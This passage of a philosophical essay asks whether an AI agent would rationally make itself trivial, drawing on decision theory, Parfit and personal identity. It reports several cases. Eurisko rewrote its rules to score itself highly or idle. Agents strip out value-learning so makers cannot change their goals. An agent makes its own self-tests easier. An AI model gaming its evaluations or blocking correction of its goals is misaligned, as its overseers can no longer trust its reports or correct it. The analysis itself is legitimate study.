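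For example, a sponsor who can read the chess agent's code might promise to arrange results worth 0.9 per step if the agent becomes a simpleton. If the promise is false, the simpleton will get 0.1 per step. If the agent believes the promise with probability p, accepting is worth 1.5 + 7.2p, which exceeds the 6 from refusing when p is above 0.625. So the same realistic agent could agree to become a trivial program even though it would refuse to declare everything worth 1.

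The theorem also protects only the agent's original goal, not its intelligence. A realistic Solver whose goal was to print zeros could replace itself with the two-line loop and, by the theorem's standard, do no harm.

Everitt and colleagues mention two smaller losses of ability that a realistic agent might choose. If its makers want its utility function to improve as it learns more about what they value, the agent will want to remove that learning, because otherwise its later self would pursue different goals. If they make it explore more than its own estimates justify, it may remove the extra exploration.

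### When thinking has a cost

Orseau and Ring's agents run on an imaginary machine that carries out infinite computations instantly, so they save nothing by becoming simpler. They also gain nothing by becoming cleverer, since their original program already makes the best choices available. A real agent needs time, energy and memory to think, which gives it a reason to improve its program and perhaps to discard parts it no longer needs.

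Suppose a Solver that wants zeros gets 1 for each one, and running its planner costs 0.001 per step. With γ = 0.999, its total is 999 if it keeps the planner and 1,000 if it deletes the planner and nothing goes wrong. But suppose something could stop the printer permanently, and only the planner could prevent this. If such a threat has a probability of h at each step, a Solver without a planner can expect

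1/(1 − 0.999(1 − h))

This falls below 999 when h exceeds about one in a million. So even very rare threats can justify a resource-intensive planner, because the loss would last forever. A patient agent with a trivial goal therefore shouldn't become a trivial program unless it is extremely safe or can delegate its protection.

### Mistakes that an agent can't undo

Even an agent with no reason to become trivial might do so by mistake. Yampolskiy describes a modest real example, Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s. It searched for discoveries in many fields and could change its own rules, including the ones it used to judge its work. Lenat would leave it running overnight and often find it idle in the morning. It had changed its rules so that making no errors counted as much as making new discoveries, and then avoided errors by doing nothing.

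Another time, a rule appeared in Eurisko that did nothing except look for highly rated rules and add itself to the list of rules credited with proposing them. It got a very high rating because it seemed to be partly responsible for every success. Lenat solved these problems by putting the code that judged Eurisko's work where Eurisko couldn't change it.

Eurisko was far from superhuman, and it evidently didn't reject the new standard on the grounds that it made discoveries less likely. A realistic agent would have rejected it for that reason if it could predict the effect. Yampolskiy's main objection to optimism about such agents is that no agent can perfectly predict the effects of changing itself. An agent that judges 99% of possible changes correctly still gets one in a hundred wrong, and he expects a superintelligence to make trillions of decisions per second. He concludes that it would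 go astray as soon as somebody switched it on.

But an agent rarely needs to decide whether to change itself, and it can leave its program alone when it is unsure about a change. It can also check later changes more carefully. If the risk is 1% for the first change and halves with each later one, the total risk stays below 2%, however many changes the agent makes.

Yampolskiy's argument is stronger over eternity. An agent that changes itself forever, with at least some fixed risk of disaster each time, will almost certainly fail eventually, like the Solver without a timer. Becoming trivial is a particularly bad mistake because nothing in the two-line loop could notice or correct it. An agent that had only made itself worse at chess might still notice and restore the old version.

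An agent can also destroy its ability to learn by making changes to itself that raise its utility (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025). For example, suppose an agent forecasts rain with a general rule that is right on 80% of days, and judges possible changes by how well they would have done on the past thousand days. A table of whether it rained on each of those days scores 100%, but if the agent replaces its rule with the table, it will have no basis for forecasting tomorrow's rain. It would not yet be in a trivial loop, but it would be closer to giving a fixed and useless response to everything new.

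Safeguards against such mistakes need some part of the agent to stay the same while the rest changes. Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, argues that in all self-modification, the part that makes a change must itself stay unmodified, at least while it makes the change. One example is the Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful by its present utility function. It judges those proofs against a fixed background. Lenat's repair of Eurisko worked on the same principle.

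Perrier studies what happens when an agent can change even the tests by which it describes itself. Suppose an agent scores 7 out of 10 on its own test of skill, and then makes the test easier without becoming any more skilled. If it describes itself first and then makes the change, its record still contains a 7. If it makes the change first, it describes itself as a 10. In Perrier's notation, U is an update and R is the operation by which the system describes itself, and the two orders generally give different results:

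UR ≠ RU

Mathematically, an update that interferes with the agent's tests also interferes with any self-description built from those tests, unless the effects cancel out. Perrier uses this to question whether such a system has a stable identity, and doesn't ask whether it would make itself stupid. But the result suggests how an agent might make itself stupid without noticing. If each change also lowers the standard by which the agent judges the next one, it could gradually lose its abilities while approving each change.

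Perrier thinks superintelligence, as commonly defined, requires an agent that can change all of its parts, including these tests. This requirement seems too strong, because an agent could avoid changing the part that judges its changes, give up a little adaptability, and still outperform every human.

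## Is an agent that has made itself stupid still the intelligent agent it was?

Suppose the Solver accepts the simpleton gambit, the sponsor keeps the promise, and only the two-line loop now runs. The question of whether the Solver is intelligent could be about its decision to accept, the program that resulted, or the agent over its whole existence. The decision could have been clever even though the resulting program is stupid, and it isn't obvious that the agent that made the decision still exists.

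### Choosing to become irrational

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a man whose best plan is to lose his reason for a while. A robber breaks into his house, hears him calling the police, and orders him to open a safe full of gold. The police are fifteen minutes away, and the robber threatens to start shooting the man's children unless he gets the gold in five. If the man hands it over, the robber might still kill the whole family because they could identify the getaway car. If the man ignores the threat, the robber may kill one child to show that he is serious.

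The man remembers a book on conflict by the economist Thomas Schelling and drinks a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time. Soon he asks the robber to kill his children because he loves them. Neither threats nor torture can now make him open the safe. The robber can only flee, and he has less reason to kill the man, who seems unlikely to write down his license plate number.

Parfit concludes that taking the drug was rational on any plausible theory of rationality, but that the man's drugged behaviour is still irrational. He uses the case to reject the claim that acting on a motive can't be irrational if it is rational to give yourself that motive and would be irrational to get rid of it. While the robber is in the house, it would be irrational for the man to cure himself, even though what he does is crazy.

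The philosopher David Gauthier objected that the crazy acts are rational because they help convince the robber. *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001) changes the story to meet this objection. The robber now sees the man take the drug and knows what it does, so the man has no need to act crazily. He burns his manuscripts anyway, because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier held that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that benefits the person who has it. This would make even burning the manuscripts rational, which Parfit finds hard to believe.

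The same reasoning applies to the Solver. Installing the loop may have been clever, and it might be foolish for anyone to remove it while the sponsor is still paying, but neither makes printing a 0 clever. The drugged man can be called irrational because he still understands the threats and has aims that he can frustrate. The loop understands nothing and has no aims, so the word "irrational" doesn't apply to it.

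A decision can also be intelligent without being rational in Parfit's sense. Bostrom discusses another of Parfit's characters, who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit considers this preference irrational, but Bostrom points out that such a person could be excellent at predicting and planning. Similarly, a Solver that gave up its mind for a ridiculous reason might have planned the operation brilliantly.

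### When the drug never wears off

Parfit's man takes the drug to protect a future in which he will be sane again. Suppose the Solver earns 0.6 per step with a discount factor of 0.99, for a total of 60. Someone will destroy it with probability q unless it becomes trivial for n steps, during which it earns nothing. Accepting removes the danger completely. The expected totals are then:

- refuse: 60 × (1 − q)
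- accept: 60 × 0.99ⁿ

So the Solver should accept if q is greater than 1 − 0.99ⁿ. For a rewrite that lasts 10 steps, the threshold is about 9.6%, and for 100 steps it is about 63%. A permanent rewrite brings nothing, so the Solver would never gain by accepting one.

A permanent rewrite can still make sense if the agent cares about something besides its own later achievements. Parfit's man cares about his children, and many parents might take even a permanent drug to save their children. If the Solver's sacrifice would secure 0.3 per step from somebody else's work, accepting would be worth 30, and it should accept if q is above one half. So Parfit's conclusion about the decision doesn't require the drug to wear off, but it is much easier to reach if the drug is temporary.

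Permanence also prevents the agent from responding when circumstances change. In another of Parfit's cases, two people share a desert island, and one tries to enslave the other by threatening to set off a bomb. The victim gives himself a disposition to ignore all threats. This is sensible until a rescue party lands and the bomber threatens to kill them both unless the victim hands over a coconut. Handing it over would now bring freedom, and Parfit thinks the victim should try to lose the disposition that once protected him. An agent reduced to the two-line loop couldn't try to change itself. Before rewriting itself permanently, an agent therefore has to consider every later situation in which it might wish it could think.

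Some useful irrationality lasts. Parfit imagines Kate, a writer who believes that only her own happiness gives her reasons to act. Her strongest desire is to write good books, so she often works until she is exhausted and depressed, which is irrational by her own theory. But without the desire, her work would bore her and she would be worse off overall. Parfit lets her say that her acts are irrational although she isn't, and someone might want to say the same of the looping Solver. Kate can say this of herself because she still has the judgement that chose her way of life. The Solver once had such judgement, so whether the same can be said of it depends on whether it still does.

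### "I want to be an idiot!"

An agent might want stupidity for its own sake. In a draft of his defence of the orthogonality thesis, Armstrong considers the goal "I want to be an idiot!" (In the published version, the agent wants to be "much less efficient".) He grants that an agent with this goal could start at any level of intelligence, but it wouldn't stay there long, and it is hard to see how it could have become intelligent in the first place. He therefore excludes from the thesis goals that intrinsically refer to the agent's intelligence. He also excludes indirect cases, such as wanting to impress people who want the agent to be an idiot.

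This exception fits what Armstrong claims, though at first it looks like one made to save his thesis. He claims only that highly intelligent agents with more or less any goal can exist, and he says he won't try to show that goals and intelligence can vary freely over time. An agent that plans to become an idiot at noon, and does, is still a highly intelligent agent until noon. Such an agent could also have become intelligent in the first place. If it wanted to be an idiot as soon as it had cured every disease, it would have a strong reason to become as intelligent as possible first.

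Armstrong's own argument for the thesis gives a better reason for the exclusion. He imagines an ideal agent with enormous resources and some goal, which designs a machine to achieve that goal in the real world. If the agent does this as well as possible, he argues, the machine will be a highly intelligent agent with that goal. This may work for a goal like curing diseases, and for most goals intelligence is at worst unnecessary. But if the goal is that the machine should be an idiot, any intelligence in it is already a failure, so the best design is an idiot from the start and the argument doesn't produce an intelligent agent.

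So the exclusion is principled, but it doesn't cover every goal that causes this difficulty. The goal "print zeros forever" doesn't mention anyone's intelligence, yet in a perfectly safe world the ideal designer could build the two-line loop. The goal of seeing a green light doesn't mention intelligence either, yet it could lead an agent to accept the simpleton gambit. We can't determine which agents will stay intelligent by excluding certain goals, because whether they do also depends on their circumstances.

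Besides the resources that thinking uses, Bostrom mentions access to reliable expert advice, which may leave an agent with little use for its own intelligence. His example from nature is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. The larva doesn't reason its way to this, but an agent that chose to give up some of its intelligence might be reasoning perfectly well.

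### Must a powerful agent value its own mind?

The forum post *Self-Reference Breaks the Orthogonality Thesis*, from 2023, argues that Armstrong's exception is much wider than he suggests. Its writer extends it to goals that refer to any part of the machinery that makes an agent intelligent, and argues that every powerful agent acting on the real world must have such a goal. The argument runs roughly as follows:

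1. The agent needs a model of the world, a value function that ranks possible states of the world, and a search for actions that lead to highly ranked states.
2. The agent is part of the world it acts on, unlike a chess program, which can treat the board as separate from itself.
3. Its search may therefore find actions that interfere with its own model, and a sufficiently clever search will wirehead the model instead of improving the world.
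4. To prevent this, the value function has to include something like "don't break the world model".
5. So a powerful agent can't have just any goal. It has to value part of its own mind.

If this were right and the agent valued its model for its own sake, it would have a strong reason never to become the two-line loop, which has no model of anything.

One commenter replied that the model can be an instrumental subgoal, which the agent values only as a means. An agent that wants to do something difficult will do it better if it understands the things involved and what affects them. The commenter conceded that the agent must already have some model to see this, but that doesn't require a second final goal.

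Another reply makes much the same point about paperclips that Omohundro made about chess wins. An agent that wants real paperclips, not a high count, will use its present, undamaged model to judge any plan for tampering, and will reject the plan because it would produce few paperclips. A third commenter added that if protecting the model produces the most utility, an agent that protects it is still maximising its original value function.

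These replies seem right, but they also explain why an agent might stop valuing its mind once its mind stops being useful. The post accepts in a footnote that an agent about to die needn't care that its model will be lost too. In the comments, its writer extends this exception to an agent that has created a superintelligence with its values. After that, the first agent's own actions hardly matter, so the accuracy of its model hardly matters either. The argument therefore doesn't show that an agent would preserve its mind in one of the cases where giving it up is most tempting, when a successor can do the work.

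### Does the same agent continue?

The question of whether the Solver is still the agent it was has two meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* distinguishes whether someone still exists from whether she is still "the same person", meaning that she hasn't changed in some important way. When we say that an illness made somebody a different person, we assume that she survived it. The overwritten Solver has obviously changed in an important way, but it is less clear whether it has survived.

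Consider three cases. In the first, the Solver stores its whole program and memory, runs the loop for a year, and then reloads itself. In the second, it overwrites everything and keeps no copy. In the third, it copies itself into a second computer, which will go on pursuing its goal, and then overwrites the original. Three views of what continues give these answers:

| View | Reversible rewrite | Irreversible rewrite | Copy, then rewrite |
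|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity | The Solver survives the year | The Solver no longer exists | The Solver may continue as the copy |
| Continuity of hardware | The Solver survives | The Solver survives but is stupid | The Solver is stupid, and the copy is a new agent |
| Intelligence as a phase | One thing has two intelligent phases | One thing has outlived its intelligent phase | This depends on which thing persists |

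On a psychological-continuity view, a future being is you if it inherits your mental features through the right kind of causal chain. Early versions relied on memory alone, which absurdly implied that nobody exists during dreamless sleep. Later versions allow other causal links. For example, you had most of your current beliefs while you slept last night, and you have them now because you had them then. The stored Solver is like the sleeper, at least if its stored states are still beliefs. But the loop left by an irreversible rewrite inherits no beliefs, preferences or ability to reason. On this view, the Solver has ceased to exist rather than become stupid, and something else that is stupid is running on its computer.

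One view is that an agent remains the same agent as long as it runs on the same hardware. This resembles the view that people are biological organisms, which implies that a person could survive in an irreversible vegetative state with no mental life. Likewise, the Solver would still be the same agent now that it prints zeros. The hardware view fits animals better than software. If somebody wipes a laptop and installs a chess program, it is still the same laptop, but hardly anyone would say that the old word processor had learned chess. Bostrom also notes that software agents may be able to switch bodies easily, so they may have little reason to preserve particular hardware.

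The third view is about the word "intelligent". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sortals* explains that "kitten" is a phase sortal, a term for a kind that a thing can stop belonging to without ceasing to exist. When a kitten grows up, the cat survives. "Superintelligence" might also be a phase sortal when it is used for a particular machine. The sea squirt supports this reading, because the animal that has digested part of its brain on the rock is presumably the same one that swam there.

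Mooney, in *Criteria of Identity Without Sortals*, goes further and treats all ordinary objects like this. On this view, a car crushed into a block of metal still exists but is no longer a car, and a person who dies still exists as a corpse. Most philosophers, as Mooney acknowledges, think instead that each object belongs to some kind that it can't leave without ceasing to exist. The Solver can't survive as a two-line loop if that kind is "agent", but it can if the kind is "computer". Calling intelligence a phase therefore explains how one thing could be intelligent at one time and not at another, but it doesn't identify the thing that persists.

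### Which zeros belong to the Solver?

The choice between these views can reverse a verdict on the agent's whole existence. Suppose the Solver answers 1,000 questions perfectly and then overwrites itself irreversibly. On the psychological view, its existence ends there and includes only superhuman answers. On the hardware view, its existence also includes the endless zeros that follow. The agent's average performance therefore depends on when it stopped existing, as well as on the period being scored.

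With a reversible rewrite, both views count the zeros as part of the Solver's existence. Looping for a year in every thousand seems no worse than a long sleep. The case is harder if the program stays in storage and nobody ever sends the signal to reload it. On the psychological view, the Solver might then exist forever without thinking again, although it would have ceased to exist if somebody had deleted the program. This is odd, but no odder than the difference between a person who never wakes from a coma and one who dies.

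Perrier argues that identity under strong self-modification always depends on what someone treats as fixed, such as the agent's behaviour, causal history or physical material. For ordinary software, people supply that standard through version records and the like, but an agent that can rewrite its own tests of identity might have no stable standard of its own. The two-line loop has no such tests, so only outsiders can ask whether it is the Solver. They may reasonably use different standards for different purposes. A company that owns the computer needs to know which machine it is, while someone who was relying on the Solver's promises needs to know whether anything remains that remembers making them.

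### An agent that leaves a successor

If the Solver copies itself before overwriting itself, then for a while two programs have inherited its mind. One thing can't be identical to two different things, so many philosophers say that a future being is you only if nobody else is equally continuous with you. On this non-branching version of the psychological-continuity view, the Solver ceases to exist as soon as it makes the copy, before it has overwritten anything. But if it copies and overwrites itself at the same moment, it may move to the second computer, so its survival would, strangely, depend on a delay of one step.

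Mooney's criterion may not help either, because Mooney leaves open which kind of continuity matters. The criterion requires, roughly, a continuous series of states, each at least as similar to its neighbours as any rival state at the same time. Being a state of the same kind of thing counts most towards similarity. If copying counts as continuity, the Solver doesn't continue as the loop, because the copy is more like the Solver. But it doesn't continue as the copy either, because the copy's own earlier states are more like the copy than the Solver's are. If continuity requires the same matter, the Solver continues as the loop.

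Parfit and others conclude from cases like this that we should care whether somebody in the future is psychologically continuous with us, whether or not that person is us. Bostrom suggests that for software agents, keeping the same goals might be a key aspect of survival. *Embedded Agency* (2019) similarly treats an agent's future self as just another part of its environment. On this view, building a successor that shares your goals is not deeply different from making sure your own goals stay the same.

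On that approach, a Solver that builds a good successor and then becomes trivial has done something close to an ordinary upgrade, except that the old computer stays on. The successor could even be a new and much more capable design with none of the Solver's memories, although a psychological-continuity view would then give little support to calling it the same agent.

Making sure that the successor really shares the goal is the difficult part. *Embedded Agency* describes this as a problem of delegation, in which the first agent designs a second that is much more intelligent and powerful. The Solver might discover a mistake only after watching its successor work for some time, and it couldn't notice one after rewriting itself as the two-line loop. It therefore has a reason to make its rewrite reversible, or at least to delay it.
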